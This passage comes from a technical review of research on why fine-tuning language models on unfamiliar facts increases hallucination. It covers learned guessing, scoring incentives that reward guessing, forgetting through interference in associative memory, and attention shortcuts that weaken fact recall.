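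The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on two datasets, the multiple-choice test MMLU and the short-answer trivia set TriviaQA. They counted an MMLU question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct answer a probability below about 70% (a negative log-likelihood above 0.36). For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted it as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. "Unfamiliar" is therefore much broader than "Unknown" in SliCK. For example, a trivia question that the base model answered correctly five times out of 12 was unfamiliar here, but SliCK would have classed that fact as known.

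They then trained several versions that differed only in the targets they attached to the examples.

| Dataset | Targets in the fine-tuning set | Responses as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Spread evenly over A to D | Approached an even spread over A to D |
| MMLU | Unfamiliar examples half B, half C | Approached half B, half C |
| TriviaQA | True answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
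| TriviaQA | "I don't know" for unfamiliar examples | More and more "I don't know" |
| TriviaQA | The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | "I don't know" regardless of familiarity |

The MMLU models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the model with B and C targets drifted towards those letters even when the right answer was A or D. This is exactly the pattern expected if fine-tuning taught the model a blind guess, and general damage to its knowledge would not produce it. The two TriviaQA models saw equally many "I don't know" answers, but only the one that saw them on unfamiliar questions, rather than on random ones, learned to give them selectively.

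Kang and colleagues found the same kind of result with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours those that earn high rewards. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so an answer with probability p of being right had an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3. For a blind guess among four options, this is −1.75. When abstaining also earned −3, any answer with some chance of being right had a higher expected reward than abstaining, and the models increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, answering had a higher expected reward only if p was above 0.6, and the models increasingly abstained.

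A model that never produces "I don't know" can never earn a reward for it, a practical obstacle Goldberg had foreseen. The team therefore began with supervised training that made the TriviaQA model give this answer 40% of the time, then used reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

Kang and colleagues extended the same approach to longer texts. Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so they trained a separate reward model to estimate how factual a response was. Reward models are language models too, and they also guess on unfamiliar material. A reward model trained on labelled responses by GPT-3.5 came to overrate unfamiliar claims, because those responses contained true facts that it had no way to verify. A "conservative" reward model avoided this problem because it was trained on labelled responses by Llama 2 7B itself, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly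 false.

After supervised fine-tuning alone, 47% of the facts in the model's biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with conservative rewards stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model, so the improvement did not come from omitting them. It was vaguer on obscure subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, it described a series of short films with puppets, while the supervised model described a small yellow dog.

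These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning controls how a model responds to unfamiliar questions, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar training examples cause it to guess. None of the comparisons removed those examples altogether, and a model trained only on familiar questions with definite answers might well answer everything too. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. All the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

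### Guessing that begins in pretraining

Base models already guess, as the PaLM 2 base model did when it placed Benedict in Texas. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the statistics of pretraining and argue that the errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their proof uses the model as a classifier. Give it a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and count a statement as "valid" if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

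error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss, so its misclassification rate is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes |V|/|E| tiny. A calibrated model asked to produce such birthdays must therefore be wrong nearly every time. It could avoid the errors by always saying "I don't know", but its output would no longer match the text it learned from, and δ would be large.

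The paper also gives a bound that depends on how often facts recur. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If that share is 20%, a base model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The exact bound subtracts some small terms, which reduce the 20% to about 18%, minus δ, with 100 million training examples. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

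This is close to the imitation argument, but applied to pretraining instead of fine-tuning. Most people who write down a birthday know it, so a model that imitates their text learns to state birthdays even when it doesn't know them.

### Why grading keeps the guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess is right with probability p, its expected score is p, and abstaining scores 0. On 100 questions like the one about Leeds, a model that always gives its most likely answer can expect 40 points and a model that always abstains gets none, so the first model will rank higher even if both have the same knowledge.

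The incentive changes if a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score of a guess is then p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score at p = 0.4 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

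Almost all the influential tests are in the top row. Of the ten the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed how looking only at accuracy could lead a developer to reject a useful remedy. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and the method could adapt to it, every model's score improved, even with no penalty for errors.

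Scoring instructions alone can change how often a model guesses on the same questions, with the same knowledge. In the same study, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions when the prompt did not mention scoring, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, it declined 1.5%, and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. About one in ten of the additional answers was correct.

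This is good evidence that accuracy scores reward guessing, but only indirect evidence that they explain why deployed models guess. GPT-5-mini's developer faced the same leaderboards as other developers, yet the model abstained on most of the questions by default, so developers can evidently resist the incentive.

If pretraining and grading are the main causes of hallucination, fine-tuning data have a narrower role than Schulman and Goldberg gave them. The data don't create the model's ignorance, and the model can guess even if they contain no unknown facts. But they can teach it what to do when it doesn't know an answer. Pairing a question the base model can't answer with a definite answer teaches it to guess, when the example could have taught it to abstain. Removing unknown claims from ordinary chat data should therefore also reduce hallucination. *Stick to What You Know* tests this prediction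 by varying the share of claims the model already knows.

The guessing view explains forgetting errors less well. A model that has learned to guess when it doesn't know an answer should still answer "Punta Gorda" when it knows the capital of Toledo District, just as Kang's models still favoured the right answers to familiar questions. The view can explain the error only if the habit of guessing spreads to questions where the model could have recalled the fact. Kaplan and colleagues instead interpret the fall in accuracy as forgetting, and they also raise an objection based on synthetic names.

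## The view that new facts interfere with stored facts

Many facts in a neural network depend on the same parameters, so a change that adds one fact can disturb others. Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one thing after another, call the resulting loss of knowledge catastrophic forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues argue that it largely explains the errors Gekhman and colleagues found. On this view, a model that switches from "Punta Gorda" to "Belmopan" does so because training on other places disturbed what it had stored about Toledo District, and it need not have picked up a habit of guessing.

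### The decline measured as forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues did most of their work on the smaller Qwen 2.5 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions. These facts covered capitals, the countries where places are located, and the languages and countries of origin of creative works. The held-out known facts were of the same kinds.

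In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. When the team left the Unknown facts out, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points lower with Unknown facts than without them.

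Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. In the 1.5B model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. WeaklyKnown facts were an exception. The model recalled about 14% of them after training on the mixed set, but only 4 to 5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone, so training only on familiar facts can also impair recall of some other stored facts.

A milder decline appeared with ordinary instruction data, where facts are scattered through the answers. The team fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out known facts rose from 82% to 87% by the third epoch, then dropped to 79.5% by the fifth. The test had only 229 questions, and the final score was less than three points below the starting one, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

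### Invented towns and random identifiers

New facts could displace old ones simply because the model runs short of capacity. In that case, the damage should depend on how many facts the model learns, regardless of topic. If new facts instead interfere with stored facts that resemble them, the damage should depend on how similar the new and stored facts are. Kaplan and colleagues separated the effect of the number of facts from the effect of similarity by inventing places and assigning each one to a country.

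One set of places had realistic names. The team split real place names into tokens and recombined the tokens, so that Bergamo and Pasadena produced "Bergadena", and discarded any result that matched an existing place. The other set had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question ("Which country is X located in?"), and the answers were real countries, assigned at random and in roughly equal numbers. The sets ranged from a thousand to a million facts.

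The model learned every new fact in every condition. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out known facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every dataset size. A 1.5B model evidently has room for a million extra facts of this kind, so limited capacity can't explain the 39-point drop. The number of unknown questions with definite answers can't explain it alone either, because that number was the same in both sets.

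The type of answer made little difference. After training on a million facts about places with realistic names, the loss was 38 points when the answers were real countries, 38 when they were invented country names and 41 when they were random labels for countries. When the places had identifiers instead of names, the loss was 4 points for all three types of answer.

To test whether the damage rises gradually with resemblance, the team made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with tokens from the identifiers. They then measured how close each set was to real cities inside the base model, before fine-tuning. Their main measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two internal vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise cities from the model's activations. The losses below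 come from training on 10,000 facts.

| New names | Mean cosine similarity to real cities | Classifier's probability of "city" | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The rows fall in the same order in all three columns. The cosine ordering also held in two smaller repeat runs, but the classifier's held in only one of them. Similarity rises most between the first two rows, where the loss rises least. Four points are too few to say much about the shape of the curve.

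The rows of the table also differ in more than resemblance. Every identifier begins with "Loc_", and the intermediate names contain pieces of identifiers. A model could use those pieces to recognize questions from the new set, and learn responses that apply only when the pieces are present. This would protect real cities too. It is arguably a form of low overlap, but the protection would come from a label that real unknown facts lack, since an obscure real town has a name much like those of other towns.

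### Movement inside the model

Kaplan and colleagues looked for traces of the disturbance in the model's hidden states, the vectors that it computes for each token as it processes a question. They compared the vector at the end of each held-out place name before and after training, at the middle layer:

drift = average of (1 − cosine similarity between the old and new vectors)

In the runs with 10,000 invented places, drift reached about 5% within the first epoch whichever names the team used, apparently because the model was learning the question format. Drift then stayed at that level with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places. Self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's outputs, kept drift near 5% even with name-like places and also reduced forgetting.

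Under ordinary training on name-like places, the vectors for held-out places moved relative to one another, with the cosine similarity between pairs changing by about 0.07 on average. Their similarity to the invented places fell by about 0.09. The model seems to have separated the new places from the old ones, displacing some of the old ones in the process, rather than confusing Milan with Bergadena by drawing them together.

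### A memory that stores facts on top of one another

To explain why overlap should matter, Kaplan and colleagues use an associative memory, a very simple model of how a network might store facts. It represents each subject x by a vector k_x, called its key, and each answer y by a vector u_y. The entire memory is one matrix, the sum of all stored pairs:

W = Σₓ u_a(x) k_xᵀ

where a(x) is the answer stored for x. To answer a question about x, one multiplies W by the key of x and compares the result with each possible answer. The score of answer y is

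s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

Suppose the memory contains the fact that Milan is in Italy, and all keys have length 1. Multiplying W by Milan's key gives

W k_Milan = u_Italy + Σ (k_x · k_Milan) u_a(x)

where the sum runs over all the other stored subjects. The dot product k_x · k_Milan measures how far the two keys point in the same direction. If every other key were at right angles to Milan's, the sum would vanish and only Italy would remain. Otherwise each subject adds some of its own answer, in proportion to the overlap.

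A memory can tolerate a good deal of this leakage. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that a d × d matrix can store a number of facts roughly proportional to d², provided that the keys point in random directions and no two subjects share an answer. If the keys were exactly at right angles, the matrix could store only d facts, so a larger capacity requires some overlap. Random directions keep the overlaps small, but the keys of real place names are not random, because similar names have similar keys.

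Fine-tuning writes new facts into the same matrix. Take the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of each answer is the probability of that answer, minus 1 in the case of Greece. A training step moves the scores in the opposite direction, raising Greece and lowering the other countries in proportion to their probabilities. Since each score depends on W through u_y and Bergadena's key, the step changes the matrix by

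ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. The update is rank-one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row. It shrinks towards zero as the model learns the fact.

The effect on Milan follows from multiplying the update by Milan's key. The score of any answer y for Milan changes by

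η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

The term in square brackets depends only on the answers and on what the model predicted for Bergadena. Milan enters the formula only through the overlap between the two keys. Suppose η is 0.1, the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the model gives Greece almost no probability for Bergadena. The bracketed term is then about 1 for Greece, so one step raises the score of Greece for Milan by 0.071 if the keys overlap by 0.71, and leaves Milan's scores unchanged if they don't overlap.

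Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses a similar decomposition for the influence of one example on another in neural networks generally, not just when they learn facts. It has one factor for the similarity of the two examples, one for the gap between prediction and target, and one for normalisation.

A single step like this will rarely change an answer, because Italy starts with a lead. Kaplan and colleagues call that lead the margin, m: the score of the correct answer minus the score of its nearest rival. The model forgets the fact when the combined effect of all the new facts exceeds the margin. If there are M new facts, and ρ_j is the overlap between the key of new fact j and the key of the stored fact, they define the accumulated overlap as

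S = Σⱼ ρ_j² = M × (mean squared overlap)

The overlaps are squared because the new facts push the scores of different answers up and down more or less at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the sum of their squares. Treating that total as approximately normally distributed gives the forgetting rule:

Pr(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function and d is the number of dimensions of the keys. A fact with a large margin is safer. A higher learning rate or more accumulated overlap makes forgetting more likely, and more dimensions make it less likely. Four times as many new facts with the same overlaps have the same effect as halving the margin. The rule also fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts, if a fact that the model recalls only under some prompts has a small margin.

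The derivation assumes that every key stays fixed and only W changes, which fits poorly with the drift results. The keys are the hidden states whose drift Kaplan and colleagues measured, and they moved most in the runs with the most forgetting. The drift is good evidence of some kind of interference, but it doesn't confirm this mechanism.

### Checking the rule against the measured overlaps

The rule contains quantities that the paper reports, so it can be tested. Take the mean cosine similarities, 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for name-like places, as the overlaps:

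One million identifiers: S ≈ 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 202,500

Ten thousand name-like places: S ≈ 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000

The accumulated overlap is 40 times larger for the million identifiers than for the ten thousand name-like places, so under the rule the identifiers should cause far more forgetting at the same margins and learning rate. In the experiments they caused less, with a drop of at most about 4 points compared with 10.3 for the places.

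Better estimates of the name-like overlaps wouldn't help. No cosine exceeds 1, so S for ten thousand places is at most 10,000, even if every new key were identical to every stored one. For the identifiers, S is at least 202,500, because the mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean.

Sets of equal size also show a mismatch. With a million facts in each set, S is about 504,000 for name-like places and 202,500 for identifiers, so the square roots differ by a factor of only 1.6, but the losses were 39 points and 4 points, respectively. A steep function g could perhaps produce that gap, but no decreasing function can produce a reversed order.

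The paper's appendix doesn't resolve the problem. It lists the simplifications behind the rule, including that each new fact has a different answer and that none has the same answer as the stored fact. The experiments break both conditions, since a million places share a limited list of countries. According to the appendix, repeated answers only loosen the bound on the random pushes, by an amount that grows with the number of repetitions. The appendix also extends the rule to a network that stores facts in several layers, but it never calculates S from the measured cosines.

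Kaplan and colleagues present the rule as qualitative and say that only the ranking of the overlaps matters. The ranking is enough to compare the four sets of 10,000 facts, but comparing a million facts with ten thousand also requires knowing how large the overlaps are. The paper also says that S grows slowly for identifiers, which would require an overlap much closer to zero than 0.45.

A possible repair comes from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, which splits each key into a part that all facts share and a part specific to the fact:

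k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is the shared direction, e_i is a random direction for fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Two keys overlap by about α, plus a small amount that varies from pair to pair. Because of the shared part, each new fact shifts every old one in the same way. These shifts add up if all the new answers come from one region of the vocabulary. If the answers are spread over the whole range, the shifts largely cancel, leaving the slower damage from the specific parts.

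The same reasoning can be applied to the invented places. Let g_j be the push that new fact j gives to the score of some country, and let ρ̄ be the mean overlap. The total change in that score is

η Σⱼ g_j ρ_j = η ρ̄ Σⱼ g_j + η Σⱼ g_j (ρ_j − ρ̄)

Kaplan and colleagues assigned roughly equal numbers of places to each country. Once the model's predictions for the new places spread across countries in the same proportions, the pushes towards and away from any one country nearly balance. The sum Σ g_j is then close to zero, so the term with the mean overlap drops out and the damage depends on how much the overlaps vary around their mean.

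If this is right, 0.45 and 0.71 are the wrong numbers to put into the rule, because they are means and the rule would depend on how much the overlaps vary. Bergadena would matter because it is much closer to Bergamo than to most cities, while random identifiers are all about equally far from Milan. For the rule to rank a million identifiers below ten thousand name-like places, the identifiers' overlaps would have to vary less than a tenth as much as the places' overlaps. That is plausible and easy to measure, but Kaplan and colleagues report only the means. Until someone measures the variation, the experiments provide much stronger evidence that resemblance matters than that the formula is correct.

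### Small models trained on biographies

Nobody can be sure exactly which facts were in a pretrained model's training data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by training models with 44 million parameters from scratch on invented biographies. The standard set-up had 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The team tested the model on new sentences about people from its training data.

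The model was also tested on people who were not in the training data. For an unknown person, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each possible answer a probability equal to its frequency in the population. With 200 equally common universities, each gets a probability of 0.5%, and the average loss is 5.3. A model that puts 90% on a university chosen at random has an average loss of about 7.6. A loss higher than a model could get by using only the population frequencies is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

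The models went through a long plateau in which they had learned the general statistics but nothing about individuals. Then, before any fine-tuning, they began to learn facts about particular people. As they did, they became overconfident about unseen people, and their loss on those people rose above the no-knowledge level. An associative memory would behave similarly, because an unfamiliar key still overlaps with stored ones and retrieves a mixture of their answers. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about familiar ones, so their confidence retained some information about what they had learned.

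When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Fine-tuning on people from the original training data didn't cause a collapse. In one test, further training on people the model had rarely seen raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

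The team then looked for the part of the network responsible. The patterns in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, barely changed throughout fine-tuning. This suggested that the cause was in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which earlier research had identified as a store of facts. To check this, they trained a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention on 8,192 pairs of random keys and answers. Learning new pairs damaged the old ones in much the same way.

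Random keys caused damage in the tiny network, although random identifiers caused almost none in Qwen. Crowding may explain the difference. The tiny network's keys had only 64 dimensions, so thousands of random vectors inevitably overlap, and the forgetting rule predicts more damage with fewer dimensions. The timing also differed. In the biography models, the collapse came before the models had learned the new facts, whereas in Qwen the decline happened during the learning. A single process of writing new facts over old ones doesn't easily explain both patterns.

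Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning data, a practice called replay, reduced the final loss and helped the model recover damaged facts, but performance still dropped at the start. The size of the collapse probably does not predict what happens in a large model, because these models were very small and trained on one kind of text, and the fine-tuning data without replay contained only new people. The contrast between new and familiar people is more likely to carry over, since Kaplan and colleagues also found it.

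### How one new fact leaks into other answers

Researchers can also study interference by looking at where a new fact turns up, rather than at which old facts the model loses. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught models one odd text at a time. After training on a text stating that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

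The team call this priming. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to generate 1,320 texts around 12 keywords, and inserted each one separately into 20 or more consecutive training batches of eight examples. To measure the leak, they used unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colour:

priming score = average of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

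A high score doesn't always mean a wrong answer, since a word can become ten times more likely and still be very unlikely. But in some cases the keyword replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence. The keyword leaked much less into other themes, so learning about vermilion had little effect on questions about countries or jobs.

The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model assigned to the keyword in its original text before training. Priming usually occurred when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern. Rewriting the texts to lead up to the keyword more gradually, which made it less surprising, reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and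 Llama. Surprise therefore seems to be a cause of priming.

The associative memory explains part of this, because prompts about colour presumably have overlapping keys, so a new association with one should spread to the rest. It doesn't explain the threshold. The size of a single update depends on 1 minus the keyword's probability, which is 0.99 for a probability of one in a hundred and 0.99999 for one in a hundred thousand. The two updates are almost equal, yet only the rarer keyword leaks much.

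One possible explanation is that a rarer keyword needs a larger total change before the model learns it. Sun and colleagues tested this by tracking priming and memorisation of the text over the first five training steps. The two rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and the team say they still do not understand the mechanism.

They also found, partly by accident, that cancelling the largest 8% of the parameter changes after training reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered the text. In the simple memory model, the same update both stores a fact and disturbs neighbouring facts, but in real networks these two effects seem to depend on partly different parameters.

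## The view that the facts remain and recall fails

A model can answer wrongly even when training has left the stored fact intact, because recalling a fact takes several steps and any of them can fail. A fine-tuned model that answers "Belmopan" to a question about the Toledo District may still have the correct answer, Punta Gorda, in its parameters. On this view, training has changed how the model processes the question, so the words "Toledo District" now have too little influence on the answer.

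### How a transformer finds a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which update a vector for each token layer by layer. Attention weights set how much information each earlier token passes to a later one. For the prompt "The capital of Toledo District is", recall roughly follows this route:

1. Early attention layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, so that the vector for "District" represents the whole name.
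2. Feed-forward layers add associations to that vector, such as Belize, the coast and Punta Gorda.
3. Later attention layers bring the right association to the end of the prompt, where the vector already contains the information that the question is about a capital.

Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 statements each that the model completed correctly. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject's name in a band of middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35–45%, so information about the type of question seems to reach the last token first.

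The team also switched off parts of GPT-2, ten layers at a time. Switching off the early feed-forward layers removed about 88% of the related words that the name's vector would otherwise have ranked highly, while switching off attention removed less than 30%.

The name's vector encodes many associations at once, and the right one rarely ranks near the top. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer extracted the answer in 68% of the statements. When a layer did so, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the name's vector.

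However, attention can store facts as well as find them. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) held the link between name and answer in its parameters. Damage to attention could therefore destroy some facts and make others harder to retrieve.

### A shortcut that bypasses the name

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) describes how guessing could spread to questions that a model could have answered correctly. Suppose a training question asks for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor. If the model has barely any information about Wallock, the word "occupation" is a better guide to the target answer than his name. Training then makes the model rely more on "occupation" and less on the name, and this change carries over to questions about people it has ample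 information about.

Their theory uses a transformer with a single attention layer and questions of two tokens: a subject s and a prompt token p, which gives the type of question. The score of an answer y is

score(y) = α_s V(y, s) + α_p V(y, p)

where α_s and α_p are the attention weights, which sum to 1, and V(y, x) is how strongly token x favours answer y. For the correct answer a, Ghosal and colleagues call V(a, s) the *salience* of the fact. It measures how firmly the model has linked the answer to the subject.

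Let S be the salience, and let d be the amount by which the prompt token favours a generic answer such as "actor" over the correct one. If the subject gives the generic answer no support, the correct answer beats it only when

α_s S > α_p d

When d = 1, the model recalls a fact with salience 4 until attention to the name falls to 0.20, but it stops recalling a fact with salience 1.5 at 0.40. If fine-tuning lowers attention to names from 0.5 to 0.3, the model still gets the first fact right but gets the second wrong, although it stores both as firmly as before.

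Whether attention to names rises or falls depends on the training facts. For each example, the change in attention is proportional to s_rel − p_rel, where

s_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

Here φ(a) and φ(s) are the vectors for the answer and the subject, f is the model's current set of output probabilities, and W_V is the matrix that holds the associations. s_rel measures how much more attention to the subject would help the model produce the target answer, and p_rel does the same for the prompt token. With a little-known fact, p_rel tends to be larger, so training moves attention to the prompt token. Every question about an occupation shares that token, so training on Wallock lowers attention to every other name in such questions. Training on a well-known fact has the opposite effect.

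This can happen even when the facts aren't new. In simulations with a small invented language, Ghosal and colleagues included every fact in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the most common facts still led to about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest, even when the model could produce every fact in its original format. The gap shrank with more pretraining. This fits the PaLM 2 result that training on WeaklyKnown facts also did considerable harm.

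Their main experiment with a real language model used questions from PopQA, a public dataset, about what country something is in, what sport a person plays and what a person's occupation is. They kept only the training questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", then split these into a half about subjects more popular on Wikipedia, such as Chrysler, and a half about less popular ones, such as Wallock. Both halves had the same kinds of question and the same answers. All the test questions had other answers, so the shortcut could never give a correct answer.

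The model answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. On the most popular fifth of test subjects, its accuracy was about the same after either kind of training, and the gap appeared as the test included less popular subjects. The salience formula predicts this, since recall should fail first for weakly stored facts. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the subject was also lower after training on obscure subjects, in all but the first few layers.

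But accuracy was only 20.1% without fine-tuning, so both training sets helped. This comparison shows that obscure examples teach a model less, not that they make it lose answers it used to give. Results on history questions from MMLU are stronger evidence. Llama scored 61.4% after training on the questions it knew best, 55.6% after training on those it knew least, and 58.8% after training on the whole set. Adding less familiar questions therefore lowered its score. Overtraining probably doesn't explain this, because the team tuned the learning rate and early stopping separately for each set.

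### Invented people with known and unknown facts

Popularity is only a rough guide to which facts a model has learned, and some of the obscure ones may have been new to Llama. Dang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, contains 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university major and a university. Darreus Hsiao, for example, was born in 1974, died in 2017 and studied dentistry at Zhejiang University.

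The team first taught the base model the facts about 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on ordinary text. They then used half of these people as the known examples in fine-tuning and kept the other half for the test. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model. During continued pretraining, the model saw 50 versions of each biography in the fine-tuning group and between 5 and 50 versions of each biography in the test group, so that some test facts would be more familiar than others.

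They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about all four attributes for three epochs. In the baseline run, every question was about a known person. In each of four other runs, they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The real-world questions come from EntityQuestions, and the base model already answered them correctly at least some of the time.

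| Attribute with unknown facts | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 | 54.6 | 46.4 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 20.0 | 59.1 | 55.5 | 46.6 | 19.5 |
| Death year | 53.9 | 22.5 | 53.1 | 46.4 | 18.8 |
| Major | 54.5 | 59.6 | 25.5 | 45.6 | 18.3 |
| University | 53.1 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 25.2 | 15.7 |

On average, accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by 56% of its baseline value. It fell by about 1% on the other three attributes, probably because the training set still contained known examples of each. The training set had no known examples of real-world questions, and accuracy on them fell by 9% on average, ranging from 2% when the birth years were unknown to 21% when the universities were.

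Using a larger model did not prevent the damage. After one epoch, accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B. Continued pretraining on the new facts, instead of fine-tuning, did not prevent it either, and more parameter updates made it worse.

The timing is hard to explain if each newly stored fact adds to the damage. The 1.5B model could answer about half of the unknown training questions after three epochs and more than 95% after 20. Yet the loss on the replaced attribute fell from 56% to 49% over the same period. Losses on the other attributes grew from about 1% to 8%, so interference may have added to the damage later.

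### Why a few known facts help so much

Dang and colleagues also varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute from 5% to 100%. In one series of runs, they kept the known facts about that attribute in the training set. In the other, they removed them, leaving only questions about unknown people for that attribute.

When the known facts were kept, accuracy fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown facts made up most of the facts for that attribute. Without the known facts, accuracy on the attribute fell almost linearly as the number of unknown facts rose, and accuracy on real-world questions dropped after only a few. Dang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity within one kind of fact matters more than the overall share of new facts. Imperfect filtering is therefore risky, because a filter might remove 95% of the unknown facts from a dataset but leave a few on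 a subject with no known examples.

Ghosal's theory predicts this pattern, because known examples shift attention back towards the names. To look for such a change, Dang and colleagues measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began to produce the fact. They averaged this over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28, where attention to names was highest. As the share of unknown facts rose, attention to names fell along with accuracy, and both fell faster when the team removed the known facts.

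### Errors that follow shared wording

The dataset also includes 12 reasoning tasks. In one, the model must name the field a person's major belongs to, so it has to recall "dentistry" before it can answer "medicine". In 12 further runs, the team used unknown people in one reasoning task and known people in everything else. The largest loss was on the task with unknown people, as expected. The next largest were on short factual questions, including the real-world ones, not on the other reasoning tasks.

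Dang and colleagues attribute this to shared wording. If training teaches a model to rely on the words around a name, the damage should spread to other questions with the same words. The proportion of test prompt tokens that also appeared in the task with unknown people was 0.70 to 0.73 for the short questions and 0.59 to 0.62 for the other reasoning tasks.

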